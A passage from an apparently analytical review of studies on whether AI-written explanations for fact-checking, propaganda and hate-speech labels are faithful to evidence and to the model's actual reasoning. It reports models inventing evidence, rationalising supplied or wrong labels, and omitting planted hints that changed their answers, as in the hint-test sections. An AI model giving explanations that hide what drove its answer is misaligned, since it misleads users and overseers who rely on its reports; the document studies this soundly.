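A tool that makes people think should help them most when it is wrong, because a critical reader would notice the mistake. Hoferer and colleagues did not test this, as they planted no wrong highlights. They took the propagandistic passages in their accuracy test from the tool's own output and mention no independent check of them. If GPT-4o had wrongly flagged a passage, a participant who had learned to agree with GPT-4o would have scored higher on it than one who correctly called it harmless.

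Spinde and colleagues' participants probably saw some wrong highlights, since the RoBERTa model's F1 was 0.81 on the experts' labels. While the highlights were visible, people who saw the model's highlights were 0.29 standard deviations less accurate than people who saw the experts'. One would expect this if many people simply followed the highlights, though some may have had good reason to disagree with the experts.

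Asking questions may also be a better way to get people thinking than giving them explanations. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, turned an AI system's explanations into questions. In an experiment with 204 people, the questions helped participants recognise logically flawed statements better than the explanations did. This is more direct support for the idea that AI can improve judgement, because the task had right answers. But the system was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show how either format would work with a system that makes mistakes.

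In *Biased by Design* (2025), Zavolokina and colleagues accept that their propaganda-detection tool has political biases, and propose using them to make readers think more critically. This could work for readers who notice the bias and argue with it. Readers who don't notice it could adopt the tool's bias, even if they spend just as much effort on an article and score just as highly on the six scales.

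## The view that explanations misreport the evidence

An explanation that misreports the evidence can't help a reader judge a claim. In February 2024, Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo explain fact-checks of political claims and looked for such errors. Their paper is the source of the often-repeated figure that 80% of the explanations contained hallucinated details. That figure is based on 20 explanations and includes several kinds of error besides hallucination. Newer models still misreport evidence, but 80% is not a reliable estimate of how often they do so.

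### Nine types of error

Kim and colleagues took their claims from PolitiHop, a dataset based on articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Readers have to combine several pieces of evidence to reach each verdict. One claim is that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of jokes about a nation that "was founded by geniuses but is run by idiots". PolitiFact found no credible evidence that he did. Web forum users credited someone named Fritz Edmunds, and Snopes, another fact-checking site, traced the list to a post on Edmunds's blog in February 2013.

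The nine error types include three pairs. In each pair, the intrinsic error distorts the evidence and the extrinsic error adds information that is not in it. The examples in the table paraphrase those of Kim and colleagues.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic entity | Garbles a name, number or date | Web forums credit "Fritz Foxworthy" |
| Extrinsic entity | Adds a new name, number or date | Web forums credit Elon Musk |
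| Intrinsic event | Misstates what happened | Nobody could find a forum that credited Edmunds |
| Extrinsic event | Adds something that did not happen | Foxworthy discovers that Edmunds wrote his "redneck" jokes |
| Intrinsic noun phrase | Attaches a description to the wrong thing | The "original" forum user credits Edmunds (Snopes called Edmunds the original compiler) |
| Extrinsic noun phrase | Adds a new description | A "mysterious" forum user credits Edmunds |
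| Reasoning coherence | Gives reasons that do not connect | An online search finds no evidence that Foxworthy wrote a list that touches on abortion |
| Overgeneralisation | Goes further than the evidence | Edmunds spread the rumour and blamed Foxworthy |
| Irrelevant evidence | Cites something beside the point | Foxworthy is famous for his "redneck" jokes |

Only the extrinsic types are clearly hallucinated evidence. The boundaries are also blurred, since the overgeneralisation about Edmunds could equally be an extrinsic event.

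The example of irrelevant evidence does not misreport PolitiFact's article, which contains that remark about Foxworthy's jokes in almost the same words. The coherence example is also very close to a sentence in the article. A professional fact-checker's own text could therefore fail this test, but Kim and colleagues did not check this by having human-written explanations graded.

### Two debaters, a judge and a refiner

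Kim and colleagues compared four ways of getting an explanation from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The simplest, zero-shot prompting, just asks for one, and the second uses chain-of-thought. With self-refinement, the model lists the errors in its own explanation and then revises it. The fourth method, which Kim and colleagues designed, is a debate between several copies of the model:

1. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes an explanation from the claim, the gold label and the evidence.
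2. Two debaters separately look for errors in the explanation and suggest corrections. One works from the list of nine types, and the other looks for anything unfaithful without relying on the list.
3. A judge decides whether the two sets of feedback agree. If they do, the debate ends.
4. If they don't, each debater reads the other's feedback, adds points it had missed and removes points it now considers wrong. The judge then compares the new versions, up to a fixed number of rounds.
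5. A refiner receives the final feedback from both debaters and rewrites the explanation.

One debater is meant to work without the list, to catch errors that the list would lead a model to overlook. But the prompts in the paper's appendix give the list to both debaters, so they may have differed less than the description suggests.

The judge also checks only whether the debaters agree, and they can agree on a mistake, as they do in Kim and colleagues' worked example. GPT-3.5-Turbo's first explanation correctly states that the claim "suggests that comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list". One debater calls this an error because the claim *falsely* attributes the list to him. The other objects that "There is no credible evidence" is too definitive, which is fairer, because PolitiFact reported only that it had found none. After one exchange, each debater has adopted the other's objection, and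 the judge declares agreement. The refiner then changes "suggests" to "falsely suggests" and adds "as of now" to the sentence about evidence.

Self-refinement produced the same mistaken objection to the first sentence. Kim and colleagues present the two examples to show that debate is better, but both methods "corrected" a sentence that was already right.

Later research on debate is not very encouraging either. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that the basic form of debate often does worse than a single model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reviews several comparisons of debate with methods that use less computation. In one, most of the benefit came from a majority vote on the answers the models gave before reading each other's. These studies graded answers rather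 than explanations, so debate may still improve explanations. To show that it does, researchers would have to compare it with a simpler method that uses as many model calls.

### Results from 20 explanations

For the human evaluation, Kim and colleagues recruited four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed two tests of spotting errors. The workers compared each sentence with the evidence and marked any of the nine errors they found. Their agreement with one researcher was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so they seem to have applied the list fairly consistently. GPT-4 Turbo separately scored explanations for the whole test set of 445 claims, from 1 to 5, in four ways.

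| Method | Faithful explanations | Errors | Range of GPT-4 Turbo's four average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4 of 20 (20%) | 25 | 4.70–4.92 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 of 20 (5%) | 42 | 4.76–4.96 |
| Self-refinement | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 | 4.70–4.89 |
| Debate | 6 of 20 (30%) | 17 | 4.82–4.99 |

The 80% is the share of zero-shot explanations that were not faithful, 16 out of 20. A sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. With *p* = 0.8, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval gives:

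[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192

The data are consistent with GPT-3.5-Turbo failing anywhere from about 58% to 92% of the time. Even 58% would be far too high for anyone to publish its explanations unchecked.

Debate produced two more faithful explanations than zero-shot prompting. If the workers graded the same 20 claims for both methods, the result most favourable to debate is that it made two unfaithful explanations faithful and no faithful ones unfaithful, and an exact test of that gives p = 0.5. The drop from 25 errors to 17 could also easily be chance (p is about 0.28, even if the errors are independent). Kim and colleagues write that debate "significantly improves" faithfulness, but their human evaluation is too small to support this.

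Chain-of-thought did worst, with 42 errors. One possible reason is that its explanations were longer and so had more room for errors, but Kim and colleagues do not report their length. Length can have a large effect when a single error makes the whole explanation unfaithful. If each sentence independently had a 27.5% chance of containing an error, 80% of five-sentence explanations would be unfaithful, compared with 47% of two-sentence ones.

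### GPT-4 Turbo's near-perfect scores

The workers found far more errors in the chain-of-thought explanations than in the zero-shot ones, but GPT-4 Turbo's scores reflected almost none of this. It scored the chain-of-thought explanations higher in three of the four scoring methods.

Kim and colleagues measured the disagreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges rank the same items. It is 1 if they always agree on which of two items is better and 0 if there is no relation. When GPT-4 Turbo scored whole explanations, its correlation with the human judgements was 0.008 without the list of errors and 0.128 with it. When it scored one sentence at a time, the correlations were 0.105 and 0.150. If one ignores ties, even 0.150 means that GPT-4 Turbo and the workers agreed on which of two items was better only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

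Kim and colleagues recommend scoring sentence by sentence with the error list, because this produced the highest correlation. The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. All four correlations are weak, and if they come from the 80 explanations in the human evaluation, each has a standard error of about 0.08. The scores were also bunched so close to 5 that any correlation would be hard to detect.

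Newer models may be better judges of explanations. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) used a model to grade fact-check justifications, and it rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's highest, followed by Qwen2.5's and Llama 3.3's. Preliminary ratings by three human annotators were in line with the model's. But a judge that ranks models correctly by their average scores can still miss an individual explanation that cites a non-existent source.

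### How the 80% figure changed in the retelling

Kim and colleagues had already described the figure inaccurately in their introduction, where they wrote that 80% of the explanations "include hallucinated details". The workers had counted all nine types of error, including irrelevance. The paper does not break the 25 errors down by type, so the share of explanations with an invented detail could be much lower than 80%.

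Vykopal and colleagues repeat the figure in their survey as "roughly 80 %" of zero-shot explanations. They attribute it to "empirical studies" but cite only Kim and colleagues, and they mention neither the sample size nor the model. They add that the hallucinated details are often persuasive enough for human reviewers to accept them uncritically. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and in their study the human reviewers caught the errors while GPT-4 Turbo missed them. Vykopal and colleagues also say that the error list aligns model judges with human evaluation, but the correlations between the two were weak, ranging from 0.008 to 0.150.

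A different check of GPT-3.5 on PolitiFact's articles had nearly the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues gave a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo each article with PolitiFact's verdict and asked it to summarise the key evidence behind the verdict. One of the researchers and a trained student then compared 100 summaries with the articles. One of them rated all 100 as faithful, and the other rated 97 as faithful and found minor inaccuracies in three.

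Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap between 20% and 97%. A model that summarises a finished article can copy its reasoning, whereas PolitiHop supplies pieces of evidence that the model has to connect. The graders also had different instructions. DeVerna and colleagues' categories were "faithful", "minor inaccuracies", "major inaccuracies" and "hallucinated content", so a true but irrelevant remark would probably have passed. Kim and colleagues' workers checked every sentence against a list of nine kinds of error. Comparing rates of unfaithfulness between studies therefore requires knowing how strict the graders were.

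### A correct label with invented evidence

Suppose a model answers the Foxworthy claim with "False, because web forums credit Elon Musk with the list." The label is right, but the model invented the evidence for it. Vykopal and colleagues call this "verification hallucination". A benchmark that checks only labels would score the answer as fully correct, and a reader who already doubts the claim has little reason to look up the source.

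Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the gold label in the prompts, so its explanations all had the correct label, but the arguments for it could still be wrong, as they were in the 16 faulty zero-shot explanations. One of the professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) described the same problem, complaining that models "make up arguments and non-existent URLs" to suit the verdict.

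Invented quotations are the easiest kind of misreporting to prevent, because an ordinary program can search for them in the source. Pavlíček and colleagues built such a check into a procedure they call a Tribunal. Two models propose findings for or against a claim, each with a quotation, and a program confirms that the quotation appears in the passage it cites. A third model, which isn't told what the quotation is supposed to prove, decides what it establishes. The program then derives a verdict from the findings that pass these checks, or gives no verdict.

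Pavlíček and colleagues tested the Tribunal on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web. With Qwen 3.5 9B in every role, it reached a verdict on 166 claims, and 130 of the verdicts were correct. The other 36 were wrong even though every quotation behind them was genuine. In an earlier test on 100 claims, the Tribunal corrected three of a single model's wrong verdicts, but when the researchers read the findings, they found that two of the three corrections relied on faulty reasoning.

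A model can also explain the evidence correctly but give the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model received a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It correctly explained that the sentence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a safety rule in the software changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

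### Newer models with and without documents

Giving a model the documents it needs is the most direct way to reduce invented evidence, but current models still add unsupported statements. Vectara publishes a leaderboard of how often models do this when they summarise a supplied document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites its figures for 22 October 2026, when the rates for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, against 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four of the newest models.

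These rates are far below 80%, but a summary is an easier test than an explanation, since the model does not have to argue for a verdict. Chatbots did worse in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), where they answered questions about a set of documents. Twelve of 40 answers contained at least one hallucination: six of 15 from ChatGPT, four of 10 from Gemini and two of 15 from NotebookLM, a Google tool designed for working with documents. In one answer, ChatGPT described a possible US ban on TikTok as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval around the overall rate of 30% runs from about 18% to 45%.

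*RW-Post* (2026) comes closer to Kim and colleagues' test, and it includes the human explanations that theirs lacked. Three annotators graded explanations for 40 social media posts without knowing who or what had written them. They looked for unsupported inferences, misused or fabricated evidence, and labels that the explanation failed to justify. The reference explanations scored between 0.94 and 1.00, where 1 is best. Explanations can evidently pass a strict test of faithfulness, so strictness alone does not account for the low scores in Kim and colleagues' study. *RW-Post* also compared two automated fact-checking systems, and AgentFact did significantly better than LEMMA on all three criteria.

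Having the right documents doesn't ensure that a model uses them. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, one version of the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, even though the prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave no verdict on 15 of these 33. It gave verdicts on the other 18, but the software's safety rules overturned them.

Without documents, models often give the wrong label. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, using PolitiFact's six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models that relied on memory had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer, were barely better, and web search brought only moderate gains. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90, but those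 summaries included the verdict, so the model mainly had to find the right summary and copy its verdict. The low scores are partly due to the fine scale, on which "False" is an error if PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire". Even so, when a model explains its verdict from memory, the explanation will often support a verdict that PolitiFact did not give.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran a more controlled test in their Tribunal study. For each of the 300 claims, they removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The single models and the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of the leftover passages may have been relevant by chance, and the models may have remembered some answers correctly. But if a model explained a remembered answer by citing the supplied passages, the explanation would misrepresent those passages, even if the rest of it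 were true.

### FaithLens

A second model can also check each statement against the document. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to do this in *FaithLens*. The model receives a document and a claim, writes out its reasoning and an explanation, then labels the claim as faithful or hallucinated.

DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the training examples. Si and colleagues discarded those with wrong labels, kept an explanation only if it increased Llama 3.1's confidence in the right label, and filtered the examples for variety. In a second stage of training, FaithLens received a reward for each correct label, for the right format, and for each explanation that led an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 to the correct label.

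FaithLens had an average F1 of 0.864 over 12 test sets. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models of December 2025, scored 0.861, GPT-4o scored 0.761, and Llama 3.1 without the extra training scored 0.563. FaithLens and GPT-5.2 tied at 0.829 on HoVer, where checking a claim requires evidence from several documents, as in PolitiHop. FaithLens's overall lead over GPT-5.2 is negligible, but it is much cheaper to run. About 1,200 checks cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

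Checkers have clearly improved since GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly everything a 5, but they are still not accurate enough to work alone. If a checker judged 86% of both faithful and unfaithful sentences correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one sentence in about half of all faultless five-sentence explanations. A fact-checker could use the flags to decide what to reread first, but would soon tire of a tool that rejected every flagged explanation.

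FaithLens's own explanations also need checking. GPT-4.1 gave them an average of 90.4 out of 100 for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, compared with 94.4 for GPT-5.2's. Human judges compared 120 samples and found FaithLens's explanation more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, though they found GPT-4o's slightly more readable. None of these ratings measures whether an explanation is faithful to the document, and GPT-4.1 rated explanations only where the label was correct. Nor does the training reward, which depends on whether the explanation leads Llama 3.1 to the right label. A convincing invented detail could do that as well as a real one.

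## The view that explanations are written to fit the label

An explanation can report the evidence accurately and still have nothing to do with why the model chose its label. Some researchers think this is common. In their view, the model writes reasons to suit whatever label it has given or received, and could have written equally fluent ones for the opposite label. Experiments show that models can do this, and that they often leave out what changed their answer. But recent models' explanations also help predict how the models will label similar items, so they can't be entirely made up.

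### How the label shapes the explanation

A language model generates each word based on how well it continues the text so far. If that text contains the label "false", the model becomes more likely to give reasons for "false", whether or not the label is right. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) called explanations written before the answer "reasoning" and those written after it "rationalization". *LIREx* (2020) described the label as a very strong constraint that can force a model to write a spurious explanation.

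In one example from Devasier's experiment, which inserted wrong verdicts into LLaDA-8B's output, the claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a US Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date. With "false" inserted as the verdict, the model's explanation was that the date was wrong and the confirmation took place on September 26.

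Devasier then removed the inserted verdicts, masked giveaway words such as "unsupported", gave the model its own explanations and had it judge the claims again. It was right 57.3% of the time overall, but only 17.2% of the time on true claims. With human-written explanations, it was right 97.1% of the time. The explanations the model had written to fit wrong verdicts were convincing enough to mislead it.

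Asking a model for its reason afterwards doesn't help if it never had one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers gave a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Its later answers were spread across all ten, because nothing in the conversation had recorded a choice. Once it had named an option, its explanations followed that option. When the researchers put both a choice and a reason into the text beforehand, the model gave the supplied reason.

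People do something similar. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and justify the choice, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of 200 such swaps. Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. One of the nine, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply had contained only a label. Even then, six models detected the error almost every time.

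A reader can rarely tell from the wording that the label came first. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), GPT-3 could explain why a tweet was hateful and why the same tweet was not. Dataset builders may also remove wording that shows this. For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), researchers searched 10,000 model-written explanations for phrases such as "supports the given label" and had people delete or rewrite the roughly 50 that revealed the label.

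Models' explanations don't always fit their labels. *SMARTER* (2025) quotes a Llama model's explanation that describes a post as demeaning to gay people and meeting the definition of hate speech, but ends with "Therefore, the post is labeled as 'Normal.'" Training a model to avoid such contradictions would make its explanations more convincing, but not necessarily more faithful to how it reached the label.

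### PropXplain

The clearest case in the three tasks is the propaganda dataset that Hasanain and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 21,097 Arabic news paragraphs and tweets, 64% of them propagandistic, and 6,015 English items, of which 27% are. Annotators had already labelled every item, and reviewers had resolved disagreements. Hasanain and colleagues then gave OpenAI's o1 each text and its gold label, and asked it to explain in under 100 words "why the paragraph as a whole is" propagandistic or not propagandistic, according to that label. For propagandistic texts, o1 also received the persuasion techniques that the annotators had found.

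All of o1's explanations are therefore label-conditioned, and the prompt did not ask whether the label was right.

One of the English items is a fragment of speech about "every single person" whom the speaker had asked for "a half billion dollar bond". The gold label is "not propagandistic", and o1's explanation is that the text "merely conveys an individual's experience". Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training, called the same fragment propagandistic because it "presents a personal anecdote" probably intended to persuade. Both explanations are fluent, and both rely on the fact that the speaker is describing a personal experience. The fragment stops before the speaker says what those people answered, so a reader could reasonably decline to judge it.

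Hasanain and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on o1's explanations, with the label placed before the explanation, and trained another version on labels alone. The table shows how well each model detected propaganda. Micro-F1 here is the share of correct labels, and macro-F1 gives the two labels equal weight.

| Model | Arabic micro-F1 | Arabic macro-F1 | English micro-F1 | English macro-F1 |
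|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT (Arabic) or BERT (English), fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.691 |
| GPT-4o | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.649 | 0.630 |
| Llama, no extra training | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Llama, trained on labels | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.766 | 0.686 |
| Llama, trained on labels and explanations | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.675 |

Training on explanations made little difference to the labels. The main gain was that the model also produced explanations, and these were closer in meaning to o1's than the untrained model's were. Their BERTScore rose from 0.507 to 0.706 in Arabic and from 0.596 to 0.751 in English. For the fragment about the bond, the trained model switched to "not propagandistic" and explained that the fragment was "a straightforward statement" without manipulative language.

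The trained model still gave the wrong label to about 500 of the 2,248 test items, or 22%. In English, always answering "not propagandistic" would have been right 72% of the time, only six percentage points less often than the trained model. The model had learned to follow every label with a confident justification, so it presumably wrote one for most of those 500 mistakes too. Hasanain and colleagues had people rate only o1's explanations of the gold labels, so nobody knows how convincing the justifications of wrong labels were.

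### What the raters could judge

Six raters scored o1's explanations for the whole test set, with three raters for each explanation. The average score for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.35 in Arabic and 4.72 in English. The averages for clarity, plausibility and informativeness ranged from 4.26 to 4.49 in Arabic and from 4.71 to 4.76 in English.

The raters saw the text, the label and the explanation. The guidelines defined faithfulness as how accurately the explanation reflects "the reasoning behind the assigned label", but the raters could not ask the people who assigned the label what their reasoning had been. They could only judge whether the explanation was a sensible argument for the label, which is close to judging plausibility. This may be why the four scores are so similar.

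The scores might have been nearly as high if the labels had been wrong. Hasanain and colleagues could have tested this by having o1 argue for the opposite label and mixing those explanations in with the rest. If raters had also given those explanations 4.5, the original ratings would be very weak evidence that an explanation captures why a text is propaganda.

Hasanain and colleagues also report strong agreement between raters, from 0.89 to 0.95. Their index is 1 − *s*²/4, where *s*² is the variance of the ratings for one explanation and 4 is the variance if half the raters chose 1 and half chose 5. Raters who tossed a coin between 4 and 5 would have a variance of 0.25 and score 1 − 0.25/4 = 0.94. The high agreement therefore shows that raters liked nearly all the explanations, but not that they agreed on which were better.

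More careful raters would not solve the problem, because they cannot judge process faithfulness from the text alone. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate, based on something like a memorised table, with a separate calculation. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A maths teacher would accept that explanation. Only the researchers who had looked inside the model could tell that the explanation left out the rough estimate.

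Hasanain and colleagues note that explanations are hard to write by hand, and they conclude from the ratings that o1's explanations can serve as references. This is reasonable if a reference only has to be a good argument for a correct label. Reviewers had checked the labels, and the techniques supplied to o1 gave it some of the annotators' actual reasons. But the ratings don't measure whether a model trained on these references will report its own reasons. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* makes the related objection that such explanations don't guide the detection. Its system, ReCoT, writes the reasoning first, as *HARE* (2023) had done for hate speech.

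### Planting a hint

Reasoning written before the answer can also be made to fit that answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023 by testing GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern to a wrong answer on the next question and wrote detailed reasoning for it without mentioning the pattern. Planted biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

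Neither model had been trained to reason at length, and later reasoning models did better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added a Stanford professor's opinion to exam questions. One question asked which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The right answer was Mississippian, but the professor favoured Hohokam. In some responses the model said that Mississippian fitted best but chose the professor's answer, while in others it simply stated that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning training.

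Chua and Evans also tested a setup closer to the label-first design, in which they inserted a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to reconsider. When the inserted answer influenced the outcome, DeepSeek-R1's responses mentioned this only 6% of the time. The rates were 10% and 0% for the other two reasoning models, and 0% for the models without reasoning training. When a model explains its own earlier label, the explanation may therefore be especially unlikely to mention the label's influence.

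One possible cause is that models learn from ratings of their explanations. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score responses for quality, and it gave much higher scores to those that left the hint out. For example, a clear argument for the answer Hohokam looks better than a confused one that ends by deferring to a professor. The evidence is indirect, since Chua and Evans had no access to the systems that scored the models during training.

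Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Across 498 questions, asked with and without hints, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often.

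The hint most like a label already given was a statement that the model had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. Models acknowledged this hint least often, 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a hint supposedly taken from a stolen answer key.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test, so no single figure can represent a model's faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in Chua and Evans's professor test, and 74.8% in Young's study, where the hints were worded more explicitly. Young's overall figure rises from 69.7% to 82.6% with a different method of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement.

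Users may also see only the final answer and not the long reasoning before it. Using a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also covers 12 open reasoning models, 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases had an acknowledgement in the reasoning but not in the answer. A fact-checking tool that displays only a short justification could easily omit a cause that the model had given in its reasoning.

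### Evidence that explanations still carry information

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They tested three small models, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the usual hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the reasoning had affected some of those answers.

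They also sampled many responses to the same question. With 16 tries, Gemma 3 4B had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. More tries made little difference when the hint was a line of metadata or a black square beside an option. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the professor result as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. This is plausible, but someone whose post has been removed gets only one explanation, which misleads them if it leaves out the deciding factor, whatever researchers call the fault.

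The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the share with it, the score is:

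(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors (0.09/0.30), so the score is 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The models sometimes answered first and sometimes explained first, so the result also covers explanations written after the answer.

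Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The replacements were less useful, even when they came from stronger models. If explanations were written only to fit the answer, the replacements should have been just as useful, so a model's explanation seems to contain some information about that particular model.

Most of the prediction errors remained, however, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was a reasonable justification for the first answer, but the model was not following it.

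### How far this applies to the three tasks

Most of these experiments used exam questions with a single right answer, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests mostly insert one known cue and look for one expected effect. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often an explanation of why a post was labelled hateful leaves out the real reason. But the same method works wherever researchers can change one detail and see whether the label changes.

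Wang and Song tested hate speech judgements by swapping the target group in otherwise identical sentences. The swap reversed the label for between 0.9% and 10.5% of hateful sentence patterns, depending on the model. Even with a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, DeepSeek Flash explained that "I really am just going to murder that woman" did not target her as a member of a protected group. It called the same sentence hateful for all six other groups. Only the group had changed, so it must have affected the label, yet the explanation gives a general rule that the model did not apply to the other groups.

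The same study contains an explanation that was probably faithful. The definition that Wang and Song added to the prompt did not mention immigrants. With it, Hy4 Preview missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught, and explained that the definition did not list immigrants. Adding the definition had changed the labels, and the explanation correctly identified the omission as the reason. Reading this explanation and the earlier one would not have shown which to trust.

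In fact-checking, a published verdict can act as a hint. A model with web search may find PolitiFact's ruling, copy it, and write as though it had weighed the evidence itself. Researchers could test this by removing the ruling from the search results. Even when explanations reached the right verdict on misinformation, *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) found that they contained many steps that contributed nothing to it or counted against it.

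The same kind of test would work for propaganda detection, although Hasanain and colleagues did not run one. A researcher could show a model the invented passage about the minister's "butchers" twice, once under the name of a respected newspaper and once under that of a state broadcaster. If the label changed while the explanation cited only loaded language, the explanation would have left out the factor that changed the label, the named source. A rater who saw only the second version would probably still give the explanation a 5, because "butchers" is loaded language.

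## Whether similarity to a human-written text measures quality

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers instead have a program score each explanation by its similarity to a reference explanation, usually one by a professional fact-checker. These scores help compare similar systems on one dataset, but they are weak evidence that an explanation is correct. They have also become less useful as models have improved.

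### How explaining became summarising

PolitiFact publishes a long article about each claim it checks and usually ends it with a short section, often headed "Our ruling", that gives the main reasons for the verdict. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, treated the article as the text to summarise and this final section as the summary a model should produce. The articles averaged 904 words and the final sections 89.

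Their small model, DistilBERT, could not write text, so it picked four sentences from the article, a method called extractive summarisation. In the same year, Kotonya and Toni tried abstractive summarisation, in which the model writes new sentences. They hoped that simpler wording would help readers who knew little about medicine.

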